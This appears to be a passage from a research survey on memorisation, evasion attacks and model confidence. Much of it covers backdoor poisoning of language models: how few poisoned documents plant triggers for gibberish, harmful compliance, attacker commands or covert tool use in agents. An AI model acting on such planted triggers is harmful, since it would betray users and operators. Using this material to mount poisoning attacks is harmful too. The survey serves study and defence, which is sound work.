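Researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents with labelled personal details. The AUC for whole documents rose from 0.644 after one pass to 0.822 after four. But the private tokens had slightly lower scores on average than the rest, and two of the ten most strongly memorised passages contained no personal details. A long document can also have a low score even if a few names or numbers are exposed, because the score is averaged over hundreds of ordinary words.

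On real news articles, by contrast, people's names and titles of works of art had the highest average scores. The synthetic details may have behaved differently because they were invented strings, which a model cannot easily learn in one or a few passes. An audit that reports only one score per document would not show this difference.

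## Experiments on confidence and evasion attacks

If memorisation makes evasion attacks easier, it does so indirectly, possibly through over-confidence. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) argue that over-confident models are more likely to be vulnerable. They attribute the vulnerability to model capacity, which has kept growing while the standard datasets have stayed the same size.

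Their claim can mean at least three things. It may mean that a system that discards uncertain answers will let an over-confident model's mistakes through. It may mean that an attacker can use confidence scores to see which changes are working. Or it may mean that over-confidence could be a sign that the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one label to another, lies close to the data. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Very high confidence can also make attacks fail without making the model any harder to fool, which complicates all the experiments.

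### How high confidence can hide a weakness

Suppose the skin clinic's classifier has only two labels, melanoma and mole, and gives each photograph a single score *z*. A positive score means melanoma, and the probability of melanoma is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). For a photograph *x* of a melanoma, the loss is −ln *p*, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}=-(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

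An attacker with white-box access follows this gradient to raise the loss. At *z* = 5, *p* is 0.9933, so 1 − *p* is 0.0067. If the clinic multiplies every score by ten, *z* becomes 50 and 1 − *p* falls to about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup>. The other factor, ∂*z*/∂*x*, becomes only ten times larger, which offsets almost none of the fall. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds *p* to exactly 1, so an attack that calculates 1 − *p* gets a zero gradient and has no direction to follow.

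Multiplying a score by ten never changes its sign, so the classifier still gives each photograph the same label as before. The boundary also stays in place, because a photograph's distance from it, for a linear score *z* with weights *w*, is |*z*|/‖*w*‖, and both |*z*| and ‖*w*‖ grow tenfold. Any altered photograph that fooled the old classifier therefore fools the new one. An attacker can find such a photograph by dividing the scores by ten before calculating the gradient, which brings the factor in the gradient back to 0.0067.

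Real networks are often confident enough for this to matter. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose median top probability was above 0.99999, with about 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> left for the other nine labels together. That corresponds to a score of about 14 in the two-label example. The median was 0.9996 for a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 labels, and 0.994 for one trained on CIFAR-100. The gradient shrinks whether or not these networks are over-confident, which the medians alone cannot establish because most of the answers may be right.

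### Defensive distillation

An early defence called defensive distillation seemed to work because it made the network's scores unusually large. The developer trains a first network whose scores are divided by a temperature *T* before the softmax, then uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. The second network learns to produce scores that work after division by *T*, but it is used without that division, so its scores are about *T* times larger than usual.

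In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rebuilt the defence for MNIST at temperature *T* = 100. Distillation raised the average combined size of a network's raw scores from 5.8 to 482 and cut the success rate of an existing attack to 0.45%. That attack alters a few pixels at a time until the network classifies an image as a chosen wrong digit. It picks pixels by their effect on the raw scores. It gives a change from −100 to −90 as much weight as a change from 10 to 0, although only the latter noticeably affects the probabilities. Distillation made this flaw much worse. Using the probabilities instead would not have been enough to fix the attack, because their gradients vanish.

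Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the scores by 100, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and slightly changed the rule for picking pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. Because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, the comparison does not prove that distillation made networks more vulnerable, but it gives no evidence that distillation protected them.

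In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss. The two reports are compatible because a defence can stop particular attacks without moving the boundary. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built three stronger attacks that always succeeded on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a revised version.

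### Do confidence scores guide the attacker?

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tests how a model's confidence affects an attacker's search. Its main example is a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks replace words with similar ones or alter their spelling, using the model's outputs to choose which changes to make.

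The researchers made the model over-confident by dividing its scores by a very small temperature after training. This raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% without changing any of its answers. To attack this model, they first rescaled its scores with the temperature that minimised the loss on a separate set of labelled reviews. They then searched for adversarial examples on the rescaled model and tried them on the over-confident one. The table shows the model's accuracy under four attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89.0% throughout.

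| Attack | Original model | Over-confident model | Over-confident model, attacker rescales scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

Only the confidence differed between the first two columns, so it must have caused the apparent gain in robustness. Over-confidence made the search harder because the attacker cannot tell a useful change from a useless one when almost every input gets a confidence near 100%. This is the opposite of what the search claim predicts. Extreme under-confidence had a similar but weaker effect. It raised accuracy under DeepWordBug to 32.2%, but accuracy fell back to 22.0% when the attacker searched for the temperature that made the attack most effective.

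Developers can create this illusion by accident. One method of adversarial training (training on the worst permitted changes to each example) rescales its gradients in a way that pushes average confidence to 99.97%. The resulting model seemed three times as robust as the original, with 61.1% accuracy under PWWS, but its accuracy dropped to 23.1% once the attacker rescaled the scores. Raina and colleagues also reused adversarial examples from the original model, which requires no scores from the target. This lowered the target's accuracy too, but by less than rescaling did.

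Changing the temperature during training changes what the network learns. Raina and colleagues compared a model trained at a temperature of 200 with one trained in the same way at a temperature of 1, and allowed the attacker to rescale both. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, but fell by one point on unaltered reviews. They suggest that the high temperature forces the network to push the scores of different labels further apart. Some of the gain therefore seems real, at least against these attacks.

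An attacker can get similar guidance from a language model that returns only text. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker asks the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, rewords the input, asks again, and uses the change in stated confidence to decide whether to keep the new wording. The method assumes the ideal case of a calibrated model. That fits the results on film reviews, since a model that always stated 99% confidence would give the attacker no guidance until its answer changed. Over-confidence tends to make scores less informative, and therefore less useful to an attacker.

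### Do confident mistakes get past a filter?

Suppose the clinic sends a photograph to a dermatologist whenever the classifier's top confidence is below 0.9, which with two labels means a score between −2.2 and 2.2. An attacker who wants to pass off a melanoma with a score of 5 as a mole must now bring the score below −2.2 instead of just below 0, a change of 7.2 instead of 5. If the clinic multiplies all scores by ten but keeps the 0.9 cut-off, the attacker only has to reach −0.22 on the old scale, a change of 5.22. The resulting over-confidence cuts the extra change that the filter requires from 2.2 to 0.22.

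The filter claim is therefore arithmetically correct for a fixed cut-off. The clinic could fix this fault by dividing the scores by ten again, but not if the attacked photographs get higher confidence than the genuine ones, because then no cut-off will separate them.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They collected 71 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and trained each architecture again without adversarial training. They attacked both groups with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in repeated gradient steps while keeping the total change within a set budget. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a confidence filter would have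 kept the wrong answers. The adversarially trained networks were less confident when they were wrong, and a confidence cut-off could catch many of their mistakes.

The difference between the groups almost disappeared under a black-box attack called Squares, which tries random changes until the label flips. Both groups' confidence was then somewhat useful for detecting mistakes. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained networks had overfitted to the kind of attack they saw in training. The attacks' stopping rules may be part of the reason. Squares stops as soon as the input crosses the boundary, where confidence is low, while PGD keeps raising the loss after that, which makes the network more confident in its wrong answer.

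An attacker with black-box access does not have to stop at the boundary either. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, adapted the same random search to change a model's confidence while leaving its answer alone. It can raise the confidence of an answer that is already wrong, or lower the confidence of one that is right. In the most damaging combination, every wrong answer gets a confidence of 1 and every right answer gets the lowest confidence that still wins, which is 1/*K* with *K* labels. For a model with accuracy *q*, the expected calibration error is then

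$$q\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)+(1-q)=1-\frac{q}{K}$$

With three labels and an accuracy of 88%, that is 0.71. The clinic's accuracy figures would look normal while its filter sent the correctly labelled photographs to the dermatologist and let the mislabelled ones through.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an ImageNet classifier by changing each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness steps. The calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2%, although none of the classifier's answers changed. The network was well calibrated before the attack, so good calibration on ordinary data does not make a filter safe against an attacker. An adversarially trained network started with a higher calibration error, 9.0%, but the most harmful attack within the same pixel limit raised it only to 13.5%.

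A filter that relies on the confidence a language model states in words would be unreliable even without an attacker. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were poorly calibrated before any attack, and that GPT-4's calibration error rose further on most of the adversarial examples tested.

### Is over-confidence a sign of a close boundary?

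Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a link between over-confidence and distance to the decision boundary. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and used a strong attack to find the smallest change to each test image that would alter the network's prediction. They sorted the images by the size of this change into ten equal groups and compared average confidence with accuracy in each group.

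Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest for the images that were easiest to attack and close to zero for those furthest from the boundary. Confidence also rose with distance from the boundary. With invented numbers, the nearest group might have a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60, and the furthest a confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 0.998. High confidence in a single answer therefore suggests that the boundary is far away, while overconfidence, which can only be detected across a set of answers, is associated with a nearby boundary.

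Some of this pattern is almost inevitable, because networks make most of their mistakes near the boundary, and confidence can't exceed accuracy by much where accuracy is almost 100%. On ImageNet, however, the images closest to the boundary were fairly well calibrated, which Qin and colleagues tentatively attribute to the larger training set and less overfitting. Most importantly, they compare images within one network, whereas Galloway and colleagues make a claim about which networks are more vulnerable.

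Comparisons between networks give mixed results. Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. By the standard definition, a network that is right 95% of the time and nearly certain of every answer has a calibration error of about 0.05, so 0.67 is impossible for an accurate, highly confident network. The published figures look more like the average confidence on wrong answers, which the paper also measures.

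Emde and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network had a calibration error of 3.1% and an adversarially trained one had 20.7%. The higher error seems to come from under-confidence, because an attack that only raised the network's confidence in its own answers cut the error to 11.9%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the advantage of adversarial training on ImageNet models like those Grabinski and colleagues used (0.088 against 0.272), but finds that adversarial training worsens calibration across a broader range of models. Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks are consistently less over-confident, but not always better calibrated.

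Networks that are harder to evade tend to be less over-confident, but adversarial training changes both the decision boundary and the confidence. Many of the leaderboard networks were also trained on extra data that wasn't used for their ordinary counterparts. When Raina and colleagues changed confidence alone, the boundary didn't move. Over-confidence therefore doesn't cause the boundary to be close to the data, though it may be a symptom of some kinds of training that leave it there.

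Galloway and colleagues' experiments do not separate the two either. They varied weight decay and the number of bits used to store each weight, but did not vary confidence independently. One test used simple linear models to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Under the fast gradient sign method, the model with the highest test accuracy dropped from 97.0% to 18.8%, while another dropped only from 95.8% to 84.8%. This shows that test accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, but it reveals little about confidence because the two models differed in precision and training method.

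Another of their results shows that robustness near the data and sensible confidence far from it are separate properties. They started from random noise and adjusted it until released, adversarially trained networks assigned it to a chosen label with 100% confidence. The images still resembled nothing in particular, yet these networks resisted small changes to real images better than ordinary ones did.

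### Memorisation during adversarial training

Research cited in *h-calibration* (2025) found that over-confidence often accompanies overfitting, so memorisation might still influence evasion through the way networks fit their training labels. The best evidence comes from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images as adversarial training continues, but peaks and then falls on test images. Accuracy on unaltered test images may keep improving, so a developer who watches only that figure will miss the problem.

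Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, first tested whether a network can memorise adversarial examples. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and used two methods of adversarial training. TRADES, which combines the loss on the original image with a penalty for a different prediction on the adversarially altered one, reached nearly 100% training accuracy, even under attack. The other method, which trains only on the altered images, failed to learn the random labels until the researchers began with the loss on the original images and gradually shifted to the altered ones. The network had enough capacity in both cases, and the initial failure came from unstable gradients.

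Galloway and colleagues argue that this much capacity is a liability. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with strong weight decay and adversarial training. It scored about 40% under PGD, against 45.8% for a leading network with nearly 70 times as many parameters, but its accuracy on unaltered images was more than 30 points lower. However, Grabinski and colleagues note that the best results on the leaderboard often come from very large networks. Those networks also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of capacity, but it is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that a smooth fit needs many parameters.

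Dong and colleagues think robust overfitting comes from memorising labels that are too certain. Networks are normally trained to give the correct label a probability of 1. If a photograph of a melanoma already looks a little like a mole, the worst permitted change may make it ambiguous, but the network is still trained to label it "melanoma" with full confidence. Two observations support this explanation. Robust overfitting disappeared when only small changes were permitted, and largely the same images were difficult for two separately trained networks, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

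A further experiment tested the explanation by changing the training. The method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. If the average probability given to a difficult melanoma is 0.6, the penalty discourages the network from moving to 0.99. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images at the best point in training and at the end. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

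| Training | PGD, best | PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.6% | 44.9% | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| With label smoothing | 53.7% | 48.9% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| With running averages | 55.8% | 54.8% | 50.6% | 49.6% |

With running averages, the drop in accuracy under PGD from the best checkpoint to the final one shrank from 7.7 points to 1.0. The gain also held under AutoAttack, so it is unlikely to be illusory, as the gain from defensive distillation was. Label smoothing, which softens every label equally, helped much less. This suggests that it is important not to force the model to be certain about difficult images, and that lowering confidence on all images is not enough.

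This experiment intervenes, so it is stronger evidence of cause than the comparisons between networks. But the intervention changes several things at once. It limits confidence, slows the fitting of difficult labels and averages over many stages of training. Dong and colleagues also did not measure memorisation in Feldman's sense.

In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked at individual training examples instead. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the share of training images with a very low loss jumped by 20% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, just as overfitting set in. When the researchers then removed all the low-loss images from training, the loss on those that had only recently joined this group rose by only 0.01. They call this sudden and lasting confidence "over-memorisation", and they saw the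 same jump when robust overfitting began. However, because the network had already trained on the removed images, their low loss afterwards shows that it did not forget them, but not that it needed to see them in the first place.

Removing the high-confidence images during adversarial training raised final accuracy under PGD from 45.2% to 52.5% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 42.7% to 32.9%. Lin and colleagues suggest that removal discards useful information, which could explain the fall under AutoAttack but not the rise under PGD. Removal may instead have made the loss harder for PGD to climb but left the decision boundary no farther from the data. The results were more convincing when they altered these images with data augmentation instead of removing them. Final accuracy was then 50.4% under PGD and 46.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.8% and 44.3% for a network that used the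 same augmentation in the usual way.

These findings seem to conflict with the survey by Wei and colleagues, which concludes that memorisation is probably not responsible for adversarial vulnerability. They say that relevant studies are lacking and infer their conclusion from the theory that networks rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can alter. For example, a faint texture might be slightly more common in photographs of melanomas. A network could learn this texture from thousands of photographs without memorising any of them, and an attacker could then add or remove it.

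Non-robust features could explain why ordinary networks are so easy to fool, but memorisation may also contribute. The theorems about wrong labels prove that it can in some settings, and robust overfitting suggests that it does in adversarial training. Wei and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023) that comes closer to Feldman's definition, because it compares networks trained with and without particular examples. Memorising unusual examples hardly made a network more robust on examples of that kind, and memorising the ones that resembled another class blurred the boundary between the two classes. That experiment also used adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much memorisation adds to the weakness of an ordinary network.

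## Experiments on how backdoors are learned during training

An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the training process. If the clinic's data include photographs of melanomas with a blue dot, which an attacker has labelled "mole", the network's loss on those photographs stays high until it learns a feature that distinguishes them from other melanomas. The dot is the easiest such feature to learn, so training strengthens the weights that respond to it.

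In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained backdoors into networks that classify handwritten digits and road signs. For the digits, they tested all 90 pairings in which a small mark causes one digit to be classified as another. The networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of new images with the mark, and their error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In the road-sign experiment, more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker were classified as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without a backdoor. Some neurons in the later layers of the road-sign network were active only when the sticker was present.

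### A near-constant number of documents

The theorem of Manoj and Blum suggests that the success of a backdoor attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than the amount of clean data. Researchers long described these attacks by the share of training data that the attacker controls. If success depended on that share, large language models should be hard to poison, because even 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens.

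Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, in 24 set-ups with three random seeds each. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

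The experiments measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

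These runs place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. The threshold could double undetected between the smallest model and the largest, so the design supports at most the claim that it is "near-constant".

The pattern also held for a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when many fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Each batch produces only one update, however many poisoned examples it contains.

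For fine-tuning, they used a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted this curve to the attack success rate:

$$\text{success}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For 80% success, the curve gives β ≈ 30 when *n* is 1,000 and β ≈ 34 when *n* is 100,000. The dataset grows a hundredfold, but the attacker needs only about four more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the curve is only a summary of the range they tested.

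The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depends on training settings such as the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that made it switch languages, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 as the learning rate rose sixteenfold.

The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the behaviour. Producing gibberish is about as simple as a backdoor can be, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent, a model that operates a computer, run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. The gibberish experiment used a tenth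 as many poisoned documents and produced a far stronger effect. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues measured success after several further stages of clean training and ran this test with a single seed.

### Separating model size from the amount of data

In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, larger models are also trained on more clean data. The extra clean data might dilute the poison while larger models learn faster from each example, and the two effects might cancel out. To check, the team also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of data. The attack worked about equally well, so a fourfold change in clean data made little difference at a fixed model size. Two of these set-ups also nearly isolate the effect of model size, because the smaller model with doubled data saw about 24 billion tokens and the larger one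 with halved data saw about 20 billion. In both, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work.

*SilentCall* (2026) separates the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data more thoroughly, in 161 fine-tuning runs on one model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor makes an agent use a software tool without the user's knowledge. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common from about 1,000. The attack failed with 750 poisoned examples even when they made up 49% of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for a different backdoor, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore seems fairly constant for a given behaviour and training method, but it can differ twentyfold between set-ups.

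To isolate the effect of model size, researchers must keep both the clean data and the poisoned data the same. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early test of this kind, used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the tone of a text. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended mistakes as one with 770 million.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were harmful. One set taught models to answer harmful requests, another taught political bias, and the third taught a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. Larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data.

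That result was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias, neither of which needs a trigger. The backdoor trend was in the same direction, but a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 13% of the time if size made no difference. One family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend on the first two datasets. Without it, the backdoor trend becomes significant after most rounds of training, but Bowen and colleagues singled out this family only after seeing the results. They also can't tell whether larger models learn faster from few examples or lose their safety training more easily.

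Two later experiments give more direct evidence on backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, given the same data and number of training steps. Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. In the finished agent with 0.6 billion parameters, 13% of triggered prompts led to the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

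The increase in Hu and colleagues' results could come from better learning or better retention. Before the later training stages, the models had not learned the conversation format used in the test, so their low scores at that point are weak evidence of what else they had learned. In the LoRA experiment, the larger model also had a larger adapter, so the number of trainable weights changed along with the size of the underlying model. Still, none of these backdoor comparisons suggests that greater size protects a model, and several suggest that it makes poisoning easier.

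### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a model learned a backdoor only after they added clean examples to the poisoned training data. In one case, a copy of a language model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the lists for Michael alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

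Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model that has one input for the task and one for the trigger. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name always occur together, so the data do not show which of them goes with German. A penalty on large changes favours the task, because it is the stronger signal. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves only the name. The expected strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

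$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly the penalty resists linking German to the task and to the name.

Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the last term in the denominator falls almost to zero and *L* is about 0.76. If the clean data are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03. This matches the experiment, where general instruction data did not produce the backdoor. But the formula cannot explain why another model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

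These results fit with the near-constant count if the data in the other experiments already provided enough contrast. In the fine-tuning runs on Llama, Souly and colleagues included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. Once a model has learned to associate the behaviour with the trigger, further clean data add little. *SilentCall* also found that clean data largely confine the behaviour to prompts with the trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

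### Memorised or learned as a rule?

A network could acquire a backdoor by storing the poisoned examples one by one or by learning a rule such as "a blue dot means mole". Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor needs what they call memorisation capacity, but that capacity can hold a general rule as well as individual examples, so spare capacity does not show which of the two the network learned.

The clearest case of storage is a backdoor whose output is a long random sequence, because no rule could predict the sequence. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, fine-tuned a model with 1.8 billion parameters to insert such a sequence into code in response to one specific request. They trained only an adapter, which has more weights when a setting called its rank is higher. The table shows how many characters the model reproduced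 correctly.

| Adapter rank | Sequence of 100 characters | Sequence of 1,000 characters | Sequence of 10,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 47 | 36 | 4 |
| 32 | 100 | 33 | 10 |
| 64 | 100 | 59 | 24 |

The larger adapters reproduced more, as expected if the model was storing the sequence. Storage capacity probably wasn't the limit, though. A random letter or digit carries about 6 bits, so 1,000 characters need about 6,000 bits. At the 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for adapters, a few thousand parameters would be enough. The training may have been too short or too gentle to store the longer sequences. Exact copying is also a strict test, because one wrong character can cause errors in everything that follows.

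The trigger in this experiment was narrow too. When the researchers reworded the request slightly, the model wrote different code without any of the planted sequence.

Most other backdoors behave more like rules, because they work on inputs that were not in the training data. Gu and colleagues tested theirs on new images, and Souly and colleagues tested theirs on new prompts. Hu and colleagues also varied the trigger, which was a family of ordinary-looking file paths. After the first stage of fine-tuning, their largest model ran the attacker's command for 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% with paths from the poisoned documents. A model that had only stored the individual paths should have done much worse on the new ones.

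A backdoor can generalise less than the attacker wants, and how far it generalises can depend on the clean training data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7. The network then classified almost every new patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, but only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which were not in the poisoned data. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 to the same poisoned images raised that figure to 60.5%.

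Dilution also seems to affect backdoors and memorised text differently. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models trained with and without planted passages, shows that memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the training data. A password that appears once is memorised less well in a larger dataset, but the number of documents needed for the gibberish backdoor hardly changed as the data grew. This may be because all the poisoned documents reinforce the same short association, and clean text does little to weaken it because it almost never contains the trigger. To memorise a password, the model must keep many exact details that nothing else in the data reinforces. No experiment has yet compared the two in the same models.

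### Are backdoors overfitted?

Some security researchers have argued that backdoors depend on overfitting. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A new measure for overfitting and its implications for backdooring*, tested this by measuring how stable a network's answers are around an image. They add random noise to the image hundreds of times and record the share *A<sub>i</sub>* of noisy copies that get each label *i*. The measure is

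$$W=-\sum_i A_i\ln A_i$$

If a network labels every noisy copy of a photograph "mole", *W* is 0. If it labels 60% "mole" and 40% "wart", *W* is about 0.67. Average *W* was higher in networks trained in a way that increases overfitting and lower in adversarially trained networks. If backdoors relied on overfitting, *W* should therefore be high around images with the trigger.

Grosse and colleagues found that when the trigger was present, a backdoored network consistently gave the attacker's label, even after heavy noise had changed the rest of the image. They conclude that backdoors are underfitted rather than overfitted.

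"Underfitted" is an odd description of a backdoor that worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Under the definition used here, a backdoor that works equally well on training images and new ones is not overfitted, because there is no gap in performance between them. A low *W* does not rule out memorisation, because Grosse and colleagues also found lower values around ordinary training images than around test images. Their result does show that the trigger overrides the other features of images the network has never seen, as it would if the network had learned a rule. The evidence comes from small image networks, and the CIFAR-10 ones were only 63% accurate on clean images.

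They also found that networks without a planted backdoor contain similar rules. For each label, they found a small pattern that pushes every image towards that label, and *W* was as low around these patterns as around a planted trigger. An attacker may therefore be exploiting the tendency of ordinarily trained networks to rely on simple cues.

### Removing one example or all of them

Feldman's memorisation score compares training with and without a single example, which makes it a poor guide to backdoors. Suppose *s*(*k*) is the probability that a network trained with *k* blue-dot photographs labels a particular melanoma with a dot as "mole". If the photographs are interchangeable, the effect of removing all 100 is the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time:

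$$s(100)-s(0)=\sum_{k=1}^{100}\big[s(k)-s(k-1)\big]$$

If *s*(0) is 0.01 and *s*(100) is 0.99, the 100 steps between them add up to 0.98, but they need not be equal. If the network needs about 50 photographs to learn the rule, nearly all of the increase happens around the 50th, and *s*(99) is also about 0.99. Each photograph's memorisation score is only the last step, *s*(100) − *s*(99), so it is close to zero, even though removing all 100 photographs removes the backdoor.

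A single poisoned example may matter little even near the threshold for learning a backdoor. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the random seed largely determined whether the model learned the backdoor near this threshold. The probability of learning it rose from about zero with 750 poisoned examples to a substantial level with about 1,000. Even if the probability had reached 100%, each additional example would have raised it by an average of only 0.4 percentage points, far below the 50 percentage points that Feldman suggests as a cutoff for memorisation.

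Scoring the whole group instead would not show whether the network has memorised the photographs. If the clinic removed every photograph of a wart, the classifier would no longer recognise warts, but that would not mean it had merely memorised them. A high group score shows that the behaviour depends on those examples, and only tests on new inputs can show whether the network learned something general from them. A low individual score does not rule out memorisation either, because each copy of a long random sequence, like each copy of a widely copied software licence, can have a low score even though the model has plainly memorised the sequence.

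## Experiments on backdoors after fine-tuning

Developers usually train a model further before they deploy it, so an attacker needs a backdoor that survives clean training. The three-weight classifier described earlier shows that a backdoor can survive if training on clean data doesn't change the weights it depends on. In experiments on language models, some backdoors mostly disappear after a hundred clean examples, while others remain almost intact after several stages of training. Results also conflict on whether larger models retain backdoors better.

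### *Sleeper Agents*

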